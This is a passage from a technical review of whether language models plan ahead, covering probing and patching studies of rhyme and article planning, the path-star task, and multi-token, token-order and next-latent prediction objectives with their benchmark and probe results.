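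This case is convincing because the comma makes sense only if the model is going to add the rule. But strong suppression can damage a model's output in many ways, and the criterion would count some of that damage as planning. Nainani and colleagues exclude obviously nonsensical outputs, but a plausible wrong program is harder to judge.

### Redundant copies

A patch can fail even when the model uses the information at the patched position. If later positions get the rhyme from both the last word and the line break, patching only the line break leaves the original rhyme at the last word. The model then has two conflicting signals and may follow the unpatched one.

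Ma and Rui encountered this problem when searching for attention heads. Replacing any single head in Gemma-3-27B had no measurable effect, but replacing five together changed nearly half the rhymes. If they had tested only single heads, they would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that when they tried and failed to change the animal in a story, they might have missed other features involved in choosing it.

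Maar and colleagues tested for redundancy in Gemma-3-27B by preventing later positions from attending to the last word, the line break or both. When they blocked only one, the model still rhymed and prepared its lines well, although it prepared them best with both available. It did badly only when they blocked both. So the line break can determine the rhyme, as the patching showed, but the model can rhyme without it. This also qualifies Ma and Rui's claim that the model comes to read the rhyme mainly from the line break.

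The same test would be useful on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. If they could still rhyme without access to the last word, that would show they can use the information that probes find at the line break when the last word is unavailable. In the existing results, patching the last word changed about three-quarters of these models' rhymes, so it has far more influence than the line break.

### Planning and breadcrumbs

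Rofin and colleagues concluded from their correlation in Gemma 2 that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning. The rhyme and article experiments don't contradict their measurements, partly because the two sets of results concern different kinds of text. Couplets make up a tiny share of ordinary text. In most text, nothing fixes the sound or identity of a word eight tokens away, so preparing one would help a model little. Like couplets, the path puzzles in *Internal Planning in Language Models* are an exception, and information about distant steps stayed high in them.

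The two sides also mean different things by planning. Rofin and colleagues associate it with pre-caching for later positions. But when Qwen3 represents "accountant" before writing "an", the correct next token depends on the noun. The noun feature is therefore both a breadcrumb and, by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, part of a plan. A planned word can shape the text before it only by changing the next-token predictions that produce that text. So evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs doesn't rule out backward planning.

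The rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B looks more like pre-caching. The model copies the sound there several tokens before it has to produce the rhyme, and the first word of the second line probably depends very little on that sound. To establish that this is pre-caching, researchers would have to trace which losses trained the model to copy the sound.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training only weakly encourages models to plan backwards. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", teacher forcing supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. They expect more pressure to plan when reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

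Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning improves planning. The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 programming tasks on which the instruction-tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model often planned too, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In one task it represented both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign led it to write the correct formula.

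## How models are trained to predict several tokens

Next-token training rewards a model for preparing later tokens only through the losses at later positions. A multi-token objective rewards this preparation directly by also training each position to predict tokens or hidden states further ahead. Developers can remove the parts added for these predictions after training and have the model generate one token at a time. Any improvement in its writing then has to come from how the extra loss changed the rest of the model.

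### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes the best-known case against next-token training. It presents a puzzle on which a model trained this way doesn't learn to predict the next token well. This differs from the common criticism that such models fail because errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake, but that criticism assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well.

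In the puzzle, several chains of numbered nodes lead away from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal. Suppose the chains are 7→12→3→25 and 7→40→9→31, and the goal is 31. The answer is "7 40 9 31", and the model trains on it as follows:

1. After "7", it must predict "40". Two edges leave node 7, so the model has to work out which chain ends at 31.
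2. After "7 40", only one edge leads onwards. The model can find 40→9 in the prompt and copy "9".
3. After "7 40 9", the same lookup gives "31".

The model could find the first node by working backwards from the goal. But the lookup is simpler, and it works for every later node because teacher forcing supplies the true node before each one. Once the model has learned the lookup, training on those later nodes no longer helps it learn to find the route. It then has to learn the whole backward search from predicting the first node alone. A search with one wrong step usually ends at the wrong node, so a partly correct search does no better than a guess, and training can't improve it gradually.

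Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers (including a pretrained GPT-2 Large) and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ chains, they were correct about $1/d$ of the time, the accuracy expected from picking a chain at random. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed its chain to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

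The same models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. The researchers also replaced the answer in the input with identical placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most cases it failed to fit even the training data. But on some of the easier graphs it solved new examples, learning the nodes near the goal first.

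This shows that a model trained to predict the next token can still fail to do so accurately, even on data like its training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task.

It is much weaker evidence about models trained on natural text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model might similarly fail to learn how a story's backstory sets up its ending, but they don't test this. The puzzle's text also shows none of the intermediate steps of the search until after the model has committed to a chain. In ordinary text, people often write their reasoning before their conclusion, which gives a model easier steps to learn from. Next-token models do learn some look-ahead elsewhere. Those in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, for example,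 solved most of their path puzzles.

### One head per offset

Most later work builds on the objective of Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. A shared stack of layers, the trunk, processes the text as usual. Above it are $n$ heads, one for each offset, and each head is a transformer layer:

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,F_j(z_{\le t})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j(x_{t+j} \mid x_{\le t})$$

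Here $z_{\le t}$ is the trunk's states up to position $t$, $F_j$ is the head for offset $j$, and all the heads share the output matrix $U$. With $n = 3$, the loss at "in" covers the predictions of "New", "York" and "City". The model needs only $F_1$ to generate text, though the other heads can draft tokens for it to check.

Adding the logarithms treats the tokens as independent given the text so far. The loss is lowest when each head predicts the correct marginal distribution for its own token, so even a perfectly trained model could mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". The loss also doesn't force the model to put all the forecasts in a single hidden state, because each head can attend to the trunk's states at every earlier position.

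Gloeckle and colleagues give two arguments, which they call speculation, for why this loss should give more weight to tokens that determine what follows. One argument counts loss terms in the sequence 1 2 3 4 5 A B C, where only the step from 5 to A is hard to predict. If the model predicts the next three tokens at each position ($n = 3$), six terms depend on predicting that step: those for A, B and C from 5, A and B from 4, and A from 3. An ordinary token accounts for only three terms. In general, the hard step affects $n(n+1)/2$ terms, and an ordinary token accounts for $n$.

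The extra weight helps only if the earlier text contains clues about A. If the writer could just as easily have chosen something else, the extra terms mostly add noise.

The other argument uses information theory. Let $X$ be the token at offset 1 and $Y$ the token at offset 2. The entropy $H$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach, and

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

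The next-token loss has a minimum of $H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y)$. Predicting both tokens from the same position therefore counts their shared information, $I(X;Y)$, twice. In the New York example, this is 0.94, the whole entropy of the first token, because the second token, "York" or "Angeles", reveals the first. If the first token were a stylistic choice with no effect on the second, the shared information would be zero.

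Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, measured how multi-token training changes hidden states. They trained small transformers to find routes through random graphs, then compared states that led to different next tokens but the same token after that. The average cosine similarity between these states was 0.05 after next-token training and 0.23 after training to predict two tokens, so the two-token objective made the states reflect the future token they shared, as intended.

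They also found a drawback to two-token training. They trained a deliberately simple linear model with five states on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Two-token training strengthened the link from A to D, which never appears in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Rewarding a model for predicting the right outcome can therefore make it worse at distinguishing valid steps towards that outcome from invalid ones.

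### Modules that receive the token in between

DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, uses a different design. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an extra module combines the main model's state with the true next token before predicting the one after it:

$$g_t = \mathrm{Block}\big(M[\,h_t;\, e(x_{t+1})\,]\big), \qquad \hat p_2 = \mathrm{softmax}(U g_t)$$

Here $e(x_{t+1})$ is the input vector of the next token, $M$ is a matrix that merges the two vectors after normalisation, and Block is one transformer layer. More modules could continue the chain, each receiving one more true token, but DeepSeek-V3 has only one. The module's loss had a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

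This design puts less pressure on the state at "in" to forecast "York", because the module also receives "New". In the earlier example, the lowest possible loss is 1.25 for a head that doesn't see the first token and 0.31 for a module that does. The mutual-information argument doesn't apply here because the total, ignoring the weight, becomes $H(X) + H(Y \mid X)$, which counts the shared information only once.

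Training still puts some pressure on $h_t$ to hold a good summary of the text, because that makes the module's prediction easier. The module has only one layer, while the main model has 61. Because its prediction depends on the token in between, the module avoids mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles".

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the module's drafts in practice, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. This rate can't be compared with the accuracy of a linear probe at offset 2, because the probe isn't given the token at offset 1.

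### Predicting the order of tokens

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting the exact token at each offset is too hard to be a useful extra task. They instead train the model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. If a token's next appearance is at offset $j$, its score is $W - j$, where $W$ is the length of the window, and tokens that don't appear in the window get no weight. A softmax turns the scores into a target distribution, and the model learns to match it using one additional output matrix.

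The window can be as long as the training sequence, but the objective depends mostly on the next few tokens because the softmax makes each target weight about 2.7 times smaller than the one before. If no token repeats, the next token gets 63% of the weight and the first three tokens together get 95%.

### Predicting a summary of the future

Latent objectives replace the later tokens with a vector that represents them. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of summary. The simpler one lists which vocabulary items appear between offset 2 and some limit $\tau$, ignoring their order. A single head predicts a yes or no for each item.

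The other summary comes from a second language model that reads text from right to left. Trained to predict $x_{t+1}$ from everything after it, this reverse model produces a hidden state $r_{t+2}$, and the main model's head $A$ learns to match it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_t \big\| A(x_{\le t}) - r_{t+2} \big\|^2$$

The reverse model is not trained to keep parts of the later text that don't help identify $x_{t+1}$, so its summary emphasises the parts that do.

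That selectivity matters when much of the future is unrelated to the present. In one artificial task, each sequence joined independent groups of symbols. The word-list summary sped up learning only when there were few groups, while the learned summary helped at every number of groups tested. On the path-star task with two chains, the word-list summary gave perfect accuracy, but predicting individual tokens still failed on the longer graphs, even with heads for four tokens beyond the next one.

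### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the model's own hidden states as the target. A small network $f$ receives the final-layer state and the true next token, and predicts the following state:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

One loss term penalises the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$, and another penalises differences between the output head's token predictions from the two states. Training treats the real state as a fixed target, which discourages the model from lowering the loss by making all its states alike. The network can also run for several steps, taking each predicted state back in with the next true token.

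Like DeepSeek's module, $f$ receives the token in between. But $f$ can't attend to earlier positions, so $h_t$ must contain everything from the past that the next state depends on. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts the next token and the next state perfectly, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning it has enough information to forecast all the later text.

The language of Hu and colleagues, with the sequences ACA and BCB, shows why. Next-token training allows the final-layer states after A and B to be identical, because C follows both. The states after AC and BC must differ, because different tokens follow them. Since $f$ receives C in both cases, it can produce these different states only if the states after A and B already differ.

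The proof assumes perfect training, which real models only approach. On path-star graphs, next-state prediction was close to 100% accurate for all three shapes tested, from two long chains to seven shorter ones. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the next-token model solved 33% of puzzles. Next-state prediction solved 55% with one step and 59% with eight. Token heads solved 39% with one token beyond the next and 57% with eight, nearly matching next-state prediction at the longer horizon.

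### Results by size and task

On ordinary benchmarks, the results are much less uniform. The table shows scores after next-token training, followed by scores after training that also predicts individual later tokens:

| Work | Parameters | Programming (HumanEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuhri and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 30.4 → 30.7 | 39.2 → 38.6 | 35.3 → 34.8 |
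| Mahajan and colleagues | 3 billion | 30.1 → 32.1 | 41.0 → 41.1 | 26.3 → 24.5 |
| Zuhri and colleagues | 7 billion | 36.2 → 35.2 | 53.5 → 50.8 | 39.5 → 38.1 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 8 billion | 47.8 → 54.1 | 71.6 → 67.8 | 53.1 → 55.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 15.7 billion | 20.7 → 26.8 | 25.4 → 31.4 | 50.0 → 53.3 |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 228.7 billion | 44.5 → 53.7 | 72.3 → 74.0 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

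Mahajan and colleagues used a stricter version of HumanEval, and they used ARC-Challenge rather than MMLU as their general test. Scoring rules also differed, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Training models to predict several tokens improves programming most consistently, and mainly in larger models. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code and compared the results with next-token training. Predicting several tokens hurt the smallest models, but at 13 billion parameters the model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, both programming tests. The best number of tokens also varied. At 7 billion parameters, the MBPP score rose from 30.0% with next-token training to 33.8% with four tokens, but only to 30.7% with eight. The gain was larger for a model that reads individual bytes, where predicting eight bytes raised the score from 19.3% to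 32.3%.

The results on natural language were less encouraging. For models with 7 billion parameters, training to predict two tokens at once left the average score on multiple-choice tests unchanged, and training to predict four lowered it slightly. Summaries improved, but the gain shrank with more training. In mathematics, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

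Part of the disadvantage for small models may come from how researchers match model sizes. Gloeckle and colleagues gave all models of a given size the same number of parameters, so adding three heads meant removing three layers from the trunk. The finished model doesn't use those heads to generate text, so it has three fewer working layers than the next-token model it is compared with. That probably hurts a small model more than a large one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when Teoh and colleagues compared models with the same 1.3 billion working parameters, one extra token head still raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 10.52 to 10.90.

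The benefit may also disappear as models grow. In a small experiment, Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented two-token name that had appeared earlier. Training to predict two tokens helped greatly up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. They suggest that two-token training helps a model learn to copy from earlier text, and that next-token training is enough once the model can do this.

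The gains in DeepSeek's comparison are large, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the larger model's 9.2-point gain means it solved 15 more. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the comparison doesn't account for the module's extra training time. Other groups haven't reproduced the benefits consistently. In Zuhri and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiments, DeepSeek-style training scored 7.5% on GSM8K, against 53.5% for next-token training. They shortened the trunk to make room for the modules and, according to their loss formula, gave later tokens full weight, so the result may be better evidence about those choices than about DeepSeek's own model.

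Token-order prediction did better in the same experiments. At 7 billion parameters, it beat next-token training on seven of nine general benchmarks. The largest gain was on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the score rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. Results in mathematics and programming were mixed.

The learned summaries of Mahajan and colleagues helped most at 8 billion parameters. Compared with next-token training, they raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 71.8% to 76.6%, and matched the token head's gain in programming. The model trained with them scored 70.5% on GSM8K, recovering most of what the token head had lost. But training the reverse model roughly doubled the computation, and the comparison included no next-token model trained with the same total. The reported variation across three seeds is almost always zero on ARC, so the seeds probably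 changed only the evaluation.

Training a model to predict more distant tokens doesn't always help. When Mahajan and colleagues trained the extra head to predict a token chosen at random from the next 32, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 56.4%, compared with 73.6% when the head always predicted the token at offset 2.

Next-state prediction has so far helped less with ordinary language than with puzzles. When Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the two-step version averaged 59.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for next-token training, and its perplexity was slightly worse. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) concludes from this line of work that predicting representations of later tokens can make training substantially more efficient. The evidence for that is good on planning puzzles, but the gain on general language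 tasks was small at this model size. Czinczoll and colleagues found that models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on token-level objectives did better on Countdown but worse on general benchmarks.

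## The same probes on next-token and multi-token models

Running the same probes on next-token and multi-token models shows more directly than benchmarks how multi-token training changes hidden states. Czinczoll and colleagues did this for six training objectives at one model size. Multi-token training generally made tokens at offset 2 and beyond easier to read from the hidden states, but it often made the next token harder to read. It's less clear how much of the gain is new information, because the probes read the same layer that the extra losses train.

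### Six objectives at one size

Czinczoll and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, using five random seeds for next-token training and three for each alternative. Two of the alternatives add heads for offsets 2, 3 and 4, as Gloeckle and colleagues did. In one, the heads are transformer layers, and in the other, each head is a single matrix that maps the last-layer state directly to the vocabulary. The remaining baselines are versions of DeepSeek's modules and Mahajan and colleagues' learned summaries.

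Their own objective, LightMTP, trains the model to predict its own later hidden states. A small two-layer network $g$ reads the last-layer state and predicts the layer-16 state four positions later:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ahead}} = 1 - \cos\big(g(h_{24,t}),\, h_{16,t+4}\big)$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Training adds this loss, averaged over all positions, to the next-token loss and treats the later state as a fixed target. The next-state objective of Teoh and colleagues also uses hidden states as targets, but its network receives the true tokens in between. LightMTP's network doesn't receive those tokens, so any information it uses to predict the later state must come from the state at "in". The later state draws on "New York City" through attention, so it can reflect those words as well as the token at offset 4.

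A second version of LightMTP predicts the states at offsets 1 to 4 at once. Both versions can add a penalty, called variance regularisation, that discourages the model from making its layer-16 states alike, which would make them trivial to predict.

### The probe results

For each model, Czinczoll and colleagues trained 20 linear probes on frozen last-layer states, one for each offset from 1 to 20. Each probe has about 50 million weights and had up to 1.6 million training positions, or roughly 31 weights per position. Relative to their size, these probes had far more training data than those of Ma and Rui.

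At offset 1, the models with token-level objectives lost the most accuracy relative to the next-token model. From offset 2 onwards, the multi-token models were generally more accurate than the next-token model. The model with linear heads was the most accurate at offsets 2 to 5. Its advantage over the next-token model then shrank to about that of the other multi-token models, and from offset 12 it did worse than the next-token model. LightMTP lost less accuracy at offset 1 but gained only moderately at the next few offsets.

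The model with linear heads leads because its training matched three of the 20 tests. Like a linear probe, each of its heads is a matrix from the last-layer state to the vocabulary, so at offsets 2 to 4 the probes only had to relearn matrices that already existed during training. The lead shows that the training worked, but it is only weak evidence that this model's states hold more information than those of a model whose heads were transformer layers.

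The drop from offset 12 onward is more interesting, because the model wasn't trained with heads for those offsets. Each state has 1,536 numbers. Using more of them for the exact tokens at offsets 2 to 4 may leave less room for information about topic and style, which is probably most of what anyone can predict about a token 12 places away. Czinczoll and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### The cost to the next token

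The losses at offset 1 also appear in the models' own predictions. Byte-level perplexity is $2^B$, where $B$ is the next-token loss in bits per byte of text. Lower perplexity is better. The table also shows how much more text each model trained on than the next-token model did.

| Training | Extra text | Byte-level perplexity | Increase in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | – | 1.683 | – |
| Linear heads | 20.7% | 1.698 | 0.013 |
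| Transformer heads | 11.6% | 1.712 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-style modules | 13.6% | 1.762 | 0.066 |
| Learned summaries | 0.6% | 1.685 | 0.002 |
| LightMTP, one later state | 0.6% | 1.684 | 0.001 |
| LightMTP, four later states | 1.6% | 1.683 | under 0.001 |

To relate the losses to the gains, Czinczoll and colleagues define anticipation cost:

$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\text{increase in next-token bits per byte}}{\text{total gain in probe accuracy at offsets 2 to 10}}$$

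If a method raised $B$ by 0.01 and gained five percentage points in total, the increase would be 0.002 bits per byte for each point. Four versions of LightMTP had the smallest increases per point, followed by the linear heads. The learned summaries and the DeepSeek-style modules raised $B$ about a hundred times as much per point as the best version of LightMTP.

That factor of a hundred is less impressive than it sounds. The four-state LightMTP model's perplexity matches the next-token model's to three decimal places, so the numerator of its ratio is close to zero. The ratio would therefore be very low for almost any gain, and small differences between training runs can change it enormously.

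The ratio also does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. Both methods had very high ratios, but the learned summaries raised $B$ only about one-fortieth as much as the DeepSeek-style modules did. The summaries must therefore have improved the probes very little, while the modules noticeably worsened next-token prediction. The sum also stops at offset 10, so it leaves out the range where the linear heads fell behind.

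The most important result is that LightMTP made later tokens easier to decode with almost no loss in next-token prediction, so the two do not trade off at a fixed rate. Its variance penalty improved the later-token probe results further, but raised perplexity to 1.689 or 1.694, depending on the version.

### New information or a different layer

Next-token training does not reward a model for keeping information about later tokens in its last layer, even if lower layers hold it. A multi-token model's extra heads predict later tokens from the last layer, so the information has to be present there. Czinczoll and colleagues therefore probed the last layer, where they expected the effect to be easiest to see.

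The probes might therefore be detecting a change in which layers hold the information. Probing every layer of both models and comparing the best layer of each would test this. If the gap shrank a lot, multi-token training would mostly have preserved information that the next-token model also computes. It might not shrink much, since the linear readers in *Future Lens* did about equally well at every layer of GPT-J. But GPT-J is a different model, and nobody seems to have made this comparison on a matched pair.

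Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) offer a hint in *SEED*. They fine-tuned the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems, with and without an extra drafting loss. This loss trains the last two layers to predict the tokens of a ten-token block from the input vectors of the block's earlier tokens and the keys and values stored for the text before the block. Those keys and values come from the states that leave layer 26, so the loss rewards making these states useful for predicting tokens several positions later.

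In both runs, linear probes predicted distant tokens more accurately from the states of the model trained with the drafting loss. The same confound applies, because the extra loss shapes the states that the probes read. But Lin and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' states were at each layer. The early and middle layers had barely changed, and the largest difference was near layer 26. This fits the idea that the extra loss mostly affects what reaches the late layers, though the model could also have learned some new computation just below them.

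A rise in look-ahead doesn't even require a multi-token loss, as Suleymanzade and colleagues found with LayerSkip.

### Extra text and altered baselines

Czinczoll and colleagues set each model's training length in proportion to its parameter count, including its extra heads, to avoid undertraining the larger models. As a result, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. At 12 layers, the models with linear heads trained on 69% more text than the next-token models, and the researchers consider this the most likely reason those with linear heads did better on benchmarks.

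At 24 layers, the extra text could explain part of the probe gains for the token-level methods. It can't explain the losses at offset 1, which would probably have been larger without the extra text. LightMTP's gains also need another explanation, because its models trained on at most 1.6% more text.

The baselines also differ from the methods they represent. The DeepSeek-style model has three modules instead of one and a much larger loss weight, and each module can attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity varied far more between seeds than any other method's, which suggests unstable training. These results, like those of Zuhri and colleagues, are therefore poor evidence about DeepSeek's own training.

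The learned summaries used a smaller head and a different loss from the original design. Every model that Czinczoll and colleagues probed is below the size at which token-level objectives have usually started to help, so the disadvantage at offset 1 might well be smaller in larger models.

It may also depend on the loss weights, which Czinczoll and colleagues didn't tune. Hu and colleagues trained the Belief State Transformer, which reads the start of a text forwards and a later part backwards, and predicts the first and last tokens of the gap between them. A revised version put more weight on predicting the next token, and did so as well as an ordinary model on children's stories.

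### Probes on children's stories

Teoh and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication. They trained eight-layer models on TinyStories with several objectives and fitted linear probes to each model, again one for each offset from 1 to 20. The vocabulary has only 1,000 tokens, so each probe has fewer than a million weights, and the probes trained for 20,000 steps on the full dataset. A shortage of data therefore probably didn't limit them. Teoh and colleagues also compared the probes' losses rather than their accuracy, which makes weak signals easier to detect.

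The token-level objectives again did clearly worse than next-token training at offset 1, and the probes on two of them got much worse with distance. One of the two used separate heads, and the other was the joint objective from *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025). The joint objective gives a light attention layer the current hidden state and the true tokens between the current position and the target, but no earlier states. Next-state prediction matched next-token training at offset 1 and gave the best long-range forecasts, up to 20 tokens ahead, whether the model was trained to predict one state ahead or eight.

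This comparison exaggerates how much separate heads reduce probe accuracy. In this design, the next token has its own transformer layer above the shared trunk, but the probes read the trunk. At offset 1, they skip a layer that the model uses for its own prediction, while the probes on the next-token model read the final state. The trunk probes would therefore be somewhat less accurate even if the two models predicted equally well. Czinczoll and colleagues avoided this problem by connecting the trunk directly to the next-token output.

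Token-level objectives that include later tokens still generally worsen next-token prediction. Ahn and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters and found that the next-token loss rose from 3.062 to 3.100 when the model also jointly predicted one later token, and to 3.119 with four.

In both sets of probes, training models to predict exact tokens helped mainly at short range, and training them to predict hidden states damaged next-token prediction less. This second advantage was smaller when Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text. One-step next-state prediction raised perplexity by 0.31, compared with 0.38 for one extra token head. They didn't report later-token probes for these models, so it isn't clear whether the long-range gains extend beyond simple stories.

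Their experiments also suggest why hidden states may be better targets. When they trained the predicted state to give the true token, rather than the real state's full distribution over tokens, the one-step model's states became much less informative about later tokens. For the eight-step model, the difference was marginal. A full distribution carries information about every plausible continuation, which seems to matter most when the model trains on only one step.

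### What separate probes can't compare

All of these probes test each offset separately, so they can miss improvements in joint forecasts. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a sequence starts with three random bits, and a fourth random bit decides whether the next three repeat or flip the first three. After the third bit, each later bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a state that remembers the earlier bits does no better with separate heads or separate probes. But only two continuations are possible, and a joint forecast can identify them only if the state records the first three bits.

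Ahn and colleagues expect their objective to put this kind of information into the hidden state. They argue that training with DeepSeek's modules need not do so, because each module attends to the states at all earlier positions. If they are right, DeepSeek-style training might improve drafting without making probes of a single state much more accurate.

A test by Teoh and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint forecasts. They trained models on routes through Manhattan and compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. The possible continuations are identical, so a model that tracks its position should continue both routes the same way. The next-token model did so in 65% of cases, the model with separate heads in 64% and the next-state model in 71%. The model trained with the joint objective did so in only 32%, though we would expect a higher score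 if that objective reliably produced better summaries of the future. However, the test uses each model's top choices, so near-ties between legal turns could make a good model look inconsistent.

The two kinds of training differ most clearly on path-star graphs. Hu and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict each later node of the path from a single hidden state. On graphs with two chains of five nodes, the probes could predict every node from the Belief State Transformer's state, while the next-token model's state held only part of the information. But next-token models pick a chain at random on this task, which leaves no correct path for a probe to find, so the result doesn't show how much next-token training leaves out on ordinary text. On path puzzles that both kinds of model could mostly solve, *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that the training objective had only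 weak effects.

### Better probes and better planning

Czinczoll and colleagues also tested planning on the number puzzle Countdown. The table shows how often the models solved puzzles whose targets hadn't appeared in training. The columns give the furthest offset the extra loss covered.

| Training | Up to offset 4 | Up to offset 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Transformer heads | 51.4% | 58.1% |
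| DeepSeek-style modules | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| LightMTP, one later state | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| LightMTP, four later states | 54.0% | 56.1% |

The next-token model solved 46.4%, so all of these methods helped. The learned summaries averaged 34.9%, but their accuracy collapsed late in training on two of three seeds.

The improvement seems to come from better early choices. After each equation, Czinczoll and colleagues checked whether the remaining numbers could still make the target. Throughout the solution, the models in the table kept the target reachable more often than the next-token model did. Better arithmetic alone wouldn't produce this, because a correct first equation can still leave numbers that can't make the target. In Teoh and colleagues' own Countdown models, most calculation errors came in the last equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote it as the result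 anyway.

The experiments don't establish that the models plan better because their hidden states hold more about later tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues didn't probe the models that planned better. Those models trained on Countdown puzzles with their own tokenizer, while the probed models trained on web text. The Countdown models were probably smaller, too. LightMTP's head has 1.2 million parameters on Countdown, which matches its 12-layer design, but 4.7 million in the probed model.

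Even across the web-text models, better probe results didn't reliably go with better performance. The linear heads had the best short-range probe results but scored below next-token training on the general benchmarks. The learned summaries apparently gained little on the probes, yet they did best at guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, though by a small margin (44.4% accuracy against 43.6% for next-token training).

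Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that planning ahead explains why their drafting loss improved accuracy on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.1%, a difference of about 11 of 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance. When they raised the weight of the drafting loss from 0.5 to 2, the model accepted slightly longer drafts, but accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.1%.

An intervention would be a better test. On Countdown, researchers could find the directions in the hidden state that probes use to read later tokens, remove them just before the model writes the first equation, and count how often that equation makes the target unreachable. If the extra information helps multi-token models, removing it should eliminate most of their advantage, while removing random directions should have little effect.
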